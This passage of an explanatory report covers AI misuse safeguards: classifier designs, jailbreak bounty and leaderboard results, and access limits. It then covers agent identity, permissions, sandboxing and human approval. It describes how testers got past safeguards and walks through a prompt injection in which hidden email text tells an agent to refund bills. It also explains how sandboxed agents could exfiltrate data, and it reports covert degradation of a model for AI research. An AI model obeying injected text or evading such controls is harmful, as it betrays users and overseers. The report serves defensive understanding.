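In use, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Anthropic tested each design by offering bounties to outside attackers, known as red-teamers, who tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

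| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The best-supported result is that the newest design adds less computing than the earlier one. It adds less than 1% if the earlier design added about as much as the 2025 paper reported.

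The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but would still have turned up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two designs also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed partway through the testing.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but most of that drop came from something other than the new design, because their own rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower than the figures in the table.

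In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the newest design to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the programme found one for the plain two-stage design either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no such attack is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems. Even successful attacks often make the model perform worse. Two of the attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

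### The price of a wide margin

The low refusal rate of one query in 2,000 comes from a filter for a narrow set of weapons topics. Refusals of harmless requests rise quickly when a developer wants to block something that resembles ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure is an upper limit and counts sessions, not queries, so it can't be compared directly with the rate for the weapons filter.

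The false alarms result from a deliberate choice of threshold. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At first it blocked almost all biology, including questions from people trying to understand their own lab results. An update in August cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is reasonable, though most of the burden fell on biologists.

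### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has had more success against safeguards than the participants in Anthropic's bounty program. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said its testers had found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system they tried. But the expert time needed to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

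In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put that change at roughly ten minutes to seven hours. Protection also varied widely by topic. Testers took about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credited the gains to engineering investment.

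In 2026 AISI tested the cyber misuse safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

The most useful comparison between companies is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood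 every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding such a jailbreak would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI has also tested safeguards for Anthropic, but it used the same method for all four companies. It presents the results as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because an expert would do better than its automated toolkit, in some cases finding ten times as many jailbreaks. All four models now have newer versions or successors. The results still show that the strength of safeguards depends heavily on a company's effort, because every weakness FAR.AI found already had a known defence that some rival was using. A cost of $14,000 would deter a curious teenager but not a government, and someone refused by one model can try another.

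### Who gets the stronger model

A better classifier can't fully solve the toxicologist's problem. Ray's result on judges also applies here. However good a judge is, the information it has limits how low its error rate can go. To lower that limit, the developer has to add information, most obviously about who is asking.

Anthropic does this by offering one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards, and in June 2026 only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing security work or biomedical research could apply through verification programmes. Anthropic enforces these limits by account. The service looks up what Anthropic has approved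 for that customer and applies the matching filters. This check is simple, but it relies on the approval being right and on nobody else obtaining the customer's login.

OpenAI has made similar arrangements. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

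On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models found a way through a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. AISI ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the result shows what an attacker would gain if those safeguards failed, but doesn't measure how well they work.

#### When a government sets the limit

The US government has also decided who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it banned foreign nationals from using either. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards that should have stopped Fable 5 from looking for software vulnerabilities, and had got it to identify some and produce code exploiting one of them.

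Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script to detect the cutoff, logged it at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time (Willison 2026). Like a monitor that blocks all email because it can't tell which messages leak a secret, Anthropic could comply only by enforcing a much stricter rule than the one it had received.

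The ban lasted until 30 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but gave no figures from those tests.

It is doubtful that the ban protected anyone. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could check. The company has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and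 how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, which matters most when deciding whether to withdraw a product.

### Withholding what a model has found

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and restricted knowledge their models had already produced. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted internal access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on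 widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had acted differently in the summer, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that is in use.

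Security researchers commonly give the maker of a flawed product time to repair it before they publish. Here, the repair requires everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement says these methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Publishing an attack before banks and hospitals have moved would help attackers far more than defenders.

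But this secrecy is an organisational control that can work only for a limited time. Two companies made these discoveries separately within months of each other, and a third could do the same. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She was defending research, but if she is right, withholding the results does little more than delay adversaries. The statement gives no date for publishing the results.

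### The case against restriction

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming "the private holding of two AI labs and the government officials they consult". Everyone else has to act on their word, and official messages have been inconsistent. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but a joint statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures, so bitcoin holders can't tell whether they are affected, and outside cryptographers can't check the findings because they haven't seen them.

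Restrictions also hinder research. In July Willison quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones and public attacks would show which deserve confidence. This benefit depends on researchers publishing their attacks. That is a strong argument for openness about proposed schemes such as HAWK, but a weaker one for schemes that already protect people's bank accounts.

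A restriction does more damage to research when users can't see it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, and reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Users who are told that a weaker model has answered can use a different model, but otherwise they may conclude that Fable 5 is bad at the task and publish that conclusion.

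Limits on access also differ in whom they exclude. The June ban covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Verification programmes are fairer because access depends on a person's work rather than their nationality. But they still favour organisations that can document their work over a lone security researcher or a small laboratory abroad.

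In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but raised a related worry, saying that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI loses sales under such a process, but its worry is reasonable, because a government that can decide case by case who gets a product can also favour its friends.

There is still a case for restricting the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic itself judges that Fable 5 without safeguards could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. If that is true, preventing it justifies a few months of inconvenience for professional biologists. The case is much weaker when a competitor offers the same help. GPT-5.5 was on general sale while Anthropic still limited Mythos to a small group, even though AISI found the two comparable in its cyberattack tests.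 By July the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool that it said was equal to Mythos.

### Where the developer's reach ends

Most of these controls are software that runs on the developer's computers or those of its cloud partners. They protect a model only while people have to go through that software to use it.

The download of an open-weight model contains the parameters, and therefore the refusal training, but not the developer's classifiers, account checks or records of past misuse. Retraining the model can weaken its refusal training. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A licence can forbid compromising a model, but it is a policy and cannot technically prevent it, and the developer may never learn that someone has broken the licence.

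Open weights have advantages. Researchers can study the model directly, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company, and no government can quickly switch it off for everyone. But a release can't be undone, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough, using the tests available at the time.

#### Anthropic and the US defence department

A developer can also lose the ability to monitor a model that it still legally controls. The US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to the software engineering blog akashtalole, this would have effectively barred Anthropic from government contracts.

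The two restrictions were terms of use. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract without them, and could stop supplying the model if it learned of a breach, but for the most part it could not have enforced them by technical means.

Mass surveillance consists of many small tasks, such as summarising a message or matching a name to an address, that each look like ordinary office work. A classifier could refuse a request that openly states its purpose, and a cap on volume might catch a careless user. But neither can establish whose messages these are or why someone wants to read them, the difficulty that *Local Allow, Global Deny* identified for any rule about purpose.

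The rule on autonomous weapons is even harder to check from inside the model. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on whether a person has to approve the shot, which is determined by the system around the model. The model may receive a picture and return a label without any information about what happens next.

Even these partial checks need someone to see the traffic. On a classified network that the developer can't monitor, a classifier may still run, but the developer's staff can't review what it flags or notice if someone turns it off. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in one strike of the Iran war, in which the military used the Maven targeting system.

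The department also faced a technical limit, because a new contract can permit a use but does not undo the model's refusal training. If Claude declined a task that the department considered lawful, the department would have needed Anthropic to retrain the model or supply a different version. Each side therefore needed the other's cooperation, which helps explain why they fought over the wording of a contract that neither could fully enforce with software.

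## Identity, permissions and isolation for AI agents

A developer can enforce little on a network it doesn't run, but the deployer can limit which systems an agent can log in to and which machines its programs run on. These limits work even if nobody recognises that a request is harmful. An agent that can't log in to the payroll system can't change a salary there, however an attacker words the instruction.

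Companies already apply such limits to their staff through identity and access management. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Delegation lets one party act with some of another's authority, as when an assistant books travel for a manager.

### One request, from a user to a database

Suppose Priya manages the northern region of an electricity supplier. She asks an agent which business customers have owed money for more than 60 days, and the answer is in the billing database. If the company has set things up well, her request goes through these steps:

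1. Priya signs in. The company's identity provider, the service that handles logins, checks her password and security key and issues a token, a short signed record that other software can verify.
2. The agent's software proves its own identity. A separate program checks what has started running and on which machine, then issues it a certificate that expires within, say, an hour.
3. The agent's software sends Priya's token and its own certificate to an authorisation server and asks to read invoices. The server looks up whether Priya may see them and whether this agent may act for her. If so, it issues a new token for this job alone.
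4. The model produces a tool call, in this case a search for overdue invoices. The software around the model attaches the new token, so the token never has to appear in the model's text.
5. A service in front of the database checks the token and returns only the northern region's invoices.
6. The service records the query under both Priya's name and the agent's.

Standards exist for most of this. NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenID Connect for signing in, SPIFFE for identifying running software, and OAuth 2.0 for issuing tokens that grant access. It also lists the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools and data, which uses OAuth for authorisation. Engineers call the swap in step 3 token exchange, and Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity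 and access architecture* includes it in a design for company agents.

The new token might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What the field helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Priya | The agent reading records that Priya may not see |
| Agent | Invoice assistant | A log that shows only Priya's name |
| Destination | Billing database | Someone using the token at the payroll system |
| Permitted action | Read northern invoices | The agent changing or deleting an invoice |
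| Expiry | 10:05 today | Someone using a stolen copy tomorrow |

The agent's authority on this task is the overlap of three sets:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is everything Priya is allowed to do, A is everything the company lets this agent do for anyone, and T is what the agent's software requested for this task. Priya is allowed to approve refunds, but if A doesn't include refunds, the agent can't approve one for her. The agent is allowed to serve every region, but U limits it to the north while it works for Priya. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's authority should be a subset of E.

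A credential's expiry time limits the damage from theft. A thief who copies a credential at a random point in its life has, on average, half that life left to use it. That is six months for a one-year key and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. But software can send thousands of requests in two and a half minutes, so a short life is not enough if the token grants too much access.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a secret key that the sender must use to sign each request, so a copied token is useless without the key. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker has manipulated the agent itself, because the agent's software still holds the key and will sign the requests the attacker causes it to make.

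### When an agent borrows a person's account

Many deployments skip most of these steps. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that giving an agent one's own password has quickly become common. Another common practice it describes is running the agent on a laptop under the user's account, which many developers find convenient. The post draws on public comments and conversations with companies, so it is good evidence that these practices exist but not of how common they are.

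Suppose Priya does this and asks her question about overdue invoices. The agent can now also open her email, read her staff's personnel files and approve refunds. While looking for invoices, it reads a customer's email that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to refund the customer's last three bills. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read. If the model follows the instruction, the refund system receives a valid request from Priya's account and pays.

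The log shows that Priya approved three refunds, so nobody can easily work out afterwards what happened. Security specialists want records with *non-repudiation*, meaning that people can't credibly deny what they did. When Priya denies approving the refunds, the company can't tell from the log whether to believe her. Enterprise Security Tech describes the same danger in an account of guidance from CISA and other agencies. A compromised agent with too many permissions can approve payments or change contracts and still look legitimate in the audit log.

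With its own identity and narrow permissions, the agent could still have read the same email and asked for the same refund, but the refund system would have rejected the request. The company would also have a log entry showing that the invoice assistant tried to issue a refund, which is a useful warning.

Some companies give agents a shared service account, a login meant for software, instead of lending them a person's account. But if the service account can read every region's invoices, a clerk with access to only one region can ask the agent about the others and get an answer. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

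| How the agent gets access | What it can do | What the log shows | What happens when security staff cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's login | Everything Priya can | Priya | Priya loses access too |
| A shared service account | Everything any program using the account needs | The shared account | Every program using the account stops |
| Its own identity, acting for Priya | Only what both may do and the task requires | The agent and Priya | Only this agent stops |

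Industry opinion favours separate identities for agents. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, argues that companies connect agents to existing identity systems as if the agents were people, shared accounts or simple programs, and that none of these suits software that plans and delegates. He works for WSO2, which sells identity software, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also supports a unique, short-lived identity for each agent. The argument is sound regardless of who makes it, because a company can't withdraw one agent's access separately if that agent has no access of its own.

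Long-lived keys are a related weakness. An API key is a fixed string of characters that gives a program access to a service, usually all of it. Using one is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but the key doesn't prove who is using it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that can read a laptop's files may find these keys and gain more access than anyone meant to give it.

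An agent can also gain access to a person's account by asking for it. MCP's elicitation feature lets software request more information from the user partway through a task. The software might ask "Which of these two customers did you mean?", but it could also ask for a password. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. This warning is only a policy, so protection depends on the software that displays the question and the user who reads it.

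#### Agents that belong to someone else

A company can register its own agents, but a shop has no such control over the agents its customers use. If a customer gives an agent her password, the shop's website may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at ways to issue agents credentials tied to their users, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

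Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over how Perplexity's agent identified itself to Amazon's site, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Websites usually identify visiting software by a line of text that the software sends. Any program can send a false name, so a site that wants to treat agents differently needs a signed credential it can check.

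### How much access is enough

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. Any further permission a company grants is an unnecessary risk, but withholding one the task needs stops the work.

For ordinary software, an engineer can usually work out N in advance. A payroll program reads hours, computes pay and sends a file to the bank every month, so it needs three permissions. N is almost as easy to work out for Priya's question about overdue invoices.

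But suppose she asks the agent to find out why one customer, a bakery, has stopped paying. The agent starts with the invoices and finds that the bill tripled in March. It then needs the meter readings, which look normal, and the contract, which shows that a discount expired. The contract mentions a letter of complaint, which is in a colleague's mailbox. Nobody could have listed these permissions at the start, because each step revealed what the agent would need next.

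Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. A list of permissions can't capture that sensitivity, so rules need to take into account the sequence of actions the agent has taken.

A company can deal with the bakery case in several ways, but none is fully satisfactory. One is to give the agent access to everything it might need, including all the mailboxes, and accept that this is far too much for most tasks. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause damage such as deleting whole datasets.

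It can also start with little access and add more as the agent asks for it. This keeps G close to N, but someone or something has to decide on each request. Priya could approve them herself, though people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. A rule could decide instead, for example by allowing any record about the bakery and nothing about other customers. That works well for invoices and meter readings, which carry a customer number, but badly for a mailbox, where the letter of complaint sits between messages about other people.

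Newer standards make narrow permissions easier to express. Traditional OAuth tokens carry fixed scopes, such as "read invoices", that a developer defines in advance. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request more specific access, such as one customer's invoices from one year. AuthZEN, another specification, gives applications a standard way to consult a separate policy engine before they act. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to carry the details of an authorisation from one agent to the next, so that authority shrinks each time an agent delegates.

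These standards let a company specify a narrow permission, but the company still has to decide what that permission should be. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build identity systems, told NIST that organisations have put in place less detailed control than people and agents expect. Companies have struggled for decades to keep permissions narrow for human staff, who change jobs every few years. An agent's permissions may need to change every few minutes as it switches tasks.

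How well narrow permissions contain an agent depends on the rest of the company's security. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still exploit a software flaw or find *orphaned credentials*, which are unused logins that nobody has cancelled. A company that wants to limit its agents therefore also has to clean up old accounts unrelated to AI.

### What restrictions cost in tests

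One way to restrict an agent is to settle its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tested a system called CaMeL that does this. It divides the work between two models:

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and documents and extracts details such as a date or an address.
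3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and it checks a policy before each tool call.

In Priya's case, the hidden text about refunds would reach only the second model, which can't call the refund system. The text could still make that model extract a wrong figure, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

AgentDojo tests agents on simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. The models tested are now well out of date, so the gap between the two completion rates is more informative than either rate alone.

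A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes, provided that the policies are right. But the loss varies between tasks. CaMeL does badly when the user asks for something like "do what this email asks", because the plan then depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. Finding out why the bakery's bill is unpaid is partly a task of this kind.

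The in-car assistant that Hong and colleagues tested completed more tasks with checks in place, but those checks blocked only actions that broke a known rule. CaMeL prevents an agent from deciding what to do next based on what it has just read, which agents often have good reasons to do. Restrictions therefore interfere least with routine jobs, where the company also knows best which permissions to grant.

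Both experiments tested only rules about tool calls, not identity systems. The case for short-lived tokens and separate identities rests mainly on experience with other software, where stolen long-lived keys have led to many serious breaches. That experience probably applies to agents too, because a stolen key works the same way whether an agent or a person lost it. But past breaches don't show how often narrow permissions would stop an agent from finishing legitimate work.

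### Sandboxes, network limits and gateways

Permissions determine what other systems will do for an agent. They don't limit what the agent's own code does on the machine where it runs, such as reading a file of saved passwords or connecting to an unknown website. Companies use isolation to limit those actions.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it limits | What it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|---|
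| Sandbox | Runs the agent's programs in a container or a virtual machine with its own set of files | Which files and programs the agent can reach | Harm to anything placed inside, or done through logins placed inside |
| Network allowlist | Blocks every connection except those to listed addresses | Where data can go | What the agent sends to a listed address |
| Monitored gateway | Sends all traffic through one program outside the sandbox | Which requests leave, and which credentials go with them | Harmful requests that look normal, or data in disguised form |
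| Single-use environment | Creates a new environment for each task and deletes it afterwards | What carries over to the next task, such as malware or saved passwords | Anything the agent has already done outside |

Sandboxes vary in strength. Programs in a container share the core of the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let them escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which leaves fewer ways to escape, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. A company might reasonably use a container for an agent that formats spreadsheets and a virtual machine for one that runs code from strangers.

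The allowlist does not stop an agent from leaking data through an approved site. A coding agent usually needs access to a site where programmers share code, because it downloads components from there, but anyone can also upload to such a site. An agent that follows an injected instruction can post the company's files there without contacting a forbidden address. A gateway can allow downloads and refuse uploads, but only if it can read the traffic. Since traffic is normally encrypted, the company has to set up the gateway to decrypt it.

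A gateway can also keep credentials away from the agent. The agent's code sends a request without a token, and the gateway adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. Malicious code inside the sandbox then has no token to steal. The code can still send requests through the gateway while the task lasts, so the token's permissions still need to be narrow.

AI agents need both isolation and limited permissions. If a company runs an agent in a well-isolated virtual machine but gives it an administrator's login to the billing database, the agent can delete every invoice without leaving the machine. If the agent has a token with narrow permissions but runs directly on an employee's laptop, it can find and use the employee's saved passwords.

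An agent's file access and network access also need to be limited together, as Anthropic argued in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) when it added a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's secret keys, and without file limits, it could change the system to regain network access. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can edit the project's files and contact approved addresses without asking, but it asks the user before going beyond those limits.

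In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This is one of the few published measurements of how isolation affects usefulness, and it suggests that a strict limit around an agent can make it less annoying to use. But the figure comes from one company's own staff and measures interruptions, not security failures. A sandboxed agent can still damage the project's files without asking.

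The NIST post recommends similar measures for agents on personal computers, either a sandbox or a secured *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. It offers no measurements. Vendors have also begun to combine isolation with identity. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, with optional monitoring in hardware.

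A company also has to check that its isolation still works. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test agents. Its practices include verifying and strengthening containment after an incident, before an agent resumes work.

### Standards under construction

Much of the US government's work on agent identity takes place at NIST, and name changes have made it harder to follow. According to NIST, the government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. An executive order of 29 September 2026 then directed departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Older documents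 keep the old names, and the new name doesn't mean the work now covers only superhuman systems.

| Work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched in February 2026 |
| Concept paper on agent identity | Comments closed on 2 April; practice guide planned |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since 15 September |
| Control overlays for agents | Planned as the last part of a series due in 2027 |
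| Blog posts on agent identity | Published on 27 August and 27 October |

Much of this work falls under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which has three parts: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching how agents can prove their identity. Companies write most of the standards, and the guidelines NIST gives them are voluntary.

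The concept paper is more specific, but it consists mostly of questions. It proposes that NIST and technology companies build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The proposed use cases are agents for office work, security and software development. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.

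The main message of the August post, which came out of those responses, is that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents and should apply the standards they already have. This advice helps with the shared password and the year-long key, which OAuth and SPIFFE can already replace. It helps less with the bakery case, where the difficulty is deciding what to permit. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), covers how organisations should design these systems.

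In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They are the most finished work in this area. They aren't specific to agents, but an organisation can apply them now to the tokens its agents use.

#### The control overlays

An overlay is a selection of security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to a particular kind of system. For example, an overlay can explain what the catalogue's "Least Privilege" control means for an AI model.

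In January, NIST (2026) set out a plan to publish an overview and four sets of overlays, with the set for single agents and groups of agents last. Drafts of the overview and of the overlay for predictive AI (systems that make forecasts or sort applicants) were due by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. NIST planned to finish all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed.

The project seems to be behind schedule. When NIST renamed it on 20 October, the newest document on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline. That outline, which deals with predictive AI, says an organisation should give users, services, models and data pipelines the minimum access they need. This is correct but doesn't address an agent whose needs change during a task.

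The overlays also assume an organisation already has a security programme and NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems in place. A small company that has given its agent the owner's password is far from meeting these conditions.

#### Voluntary, for now

None of this work is binding on private companies, and CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary. But lawyers expect the standards to matter. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises companies on them, notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers require of suppliers. According to National Law Review, NIST's voluntary 2023 AI risk framework appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing rules within 18 months.

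National Law Review also predicted in February that industry-specific guidance would begin to appear by the end of 2026 and that regulators would adopt it in 2027. That timeline now looks optimistic for agents, because the overlay for them is the last in a series that is already late. Regulators could still use the finished parts, such as the token guidelines.

Booth and colleagues limited their project to agents inside an organisation, where one party controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and left agents from unfamiliar outside sources for possible later work. The intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that even within the US government, agencies have no unified way to establish an agent's identity. An agency that receives a request from another agency's agent has no common register where it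 can look up that agent.

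## Human approval of AI actions

Permissions and sandboxes leave some decisions open. An agent may need a file that nobody expected it to use, or propose a payment that can't be reversed. Many systems then ask a person to approve the action. Human oversight takes three main forms, which differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
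|---|---|---|
| Approval (a human "in the loop") | Accepts or refuses each proposed action | The action waits |
| Supervision (a human "on the loop") | Watches the agent and can interrupt it | The action goes ahead |
| Rule-setting | Decides in advance what the agent may do | The action goes ahead if the rules allow it |

A company that promises "human oversight" could mean any of these, but only approval puts a person at an enforcement point. A supervisor has to notice a problem and stop the agent before the action finishes. This is realistic when the agent takes an hour to write a report, but not when it runs a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. Even so, Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes supervision as the usual arrangement in software engineering, with the developer handing over a bounded task and staying near enough to interrupt, but mostly not getting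 involved.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, competence and the power to refuse, as a case from Anthropic's internal incident log illustrates. A user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it.

Suppose the agent had asked for approval by displaying a delete command and a job number. To judge the request, the user would have needed to know whose job it was and how the agent had chosen it, a minute to look it up, and enough knowledge of the system to see what deleting the job would destroy. The power to refuse matters more when the reviewer is an employee, who has good reason not to press the "refuse" button if their manager counts approvals per hour.

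A reviewer under time pressure can't absorb pages of information, so showing more isn't always better. Kaptein and colleagues add that approval covers only the proposed action, not the steps that led to it, which an attacker can choose so that each looks harmless. They argue that most of the work is deciding when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer.

### How many reviewers it takes

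The reviewing time a company needs each day, in hours, is:

H = N × f × t ÷ 3,600

N is the number of requests a day, f is the share that go to a person, and t is the number of seconds the person spends on each. If agents raise 20,000 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on every one, H is about 167 hours, which would take 21 people working eight-hour days without a break. Thirty seconds is enough to read a short command, but not to open the spreadsheet attached to an email. At five minutes per request, the company would need 209 people.

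Sending people only the risky requests makes f much smaller, but the company then depends on the rule that selects those requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such rule. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. Most other actions, such as operating system commands and requests to websites, go to a two-stage classifier, a quick filter followed by a slower one, as in Anthropic's filter for weapons topics. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

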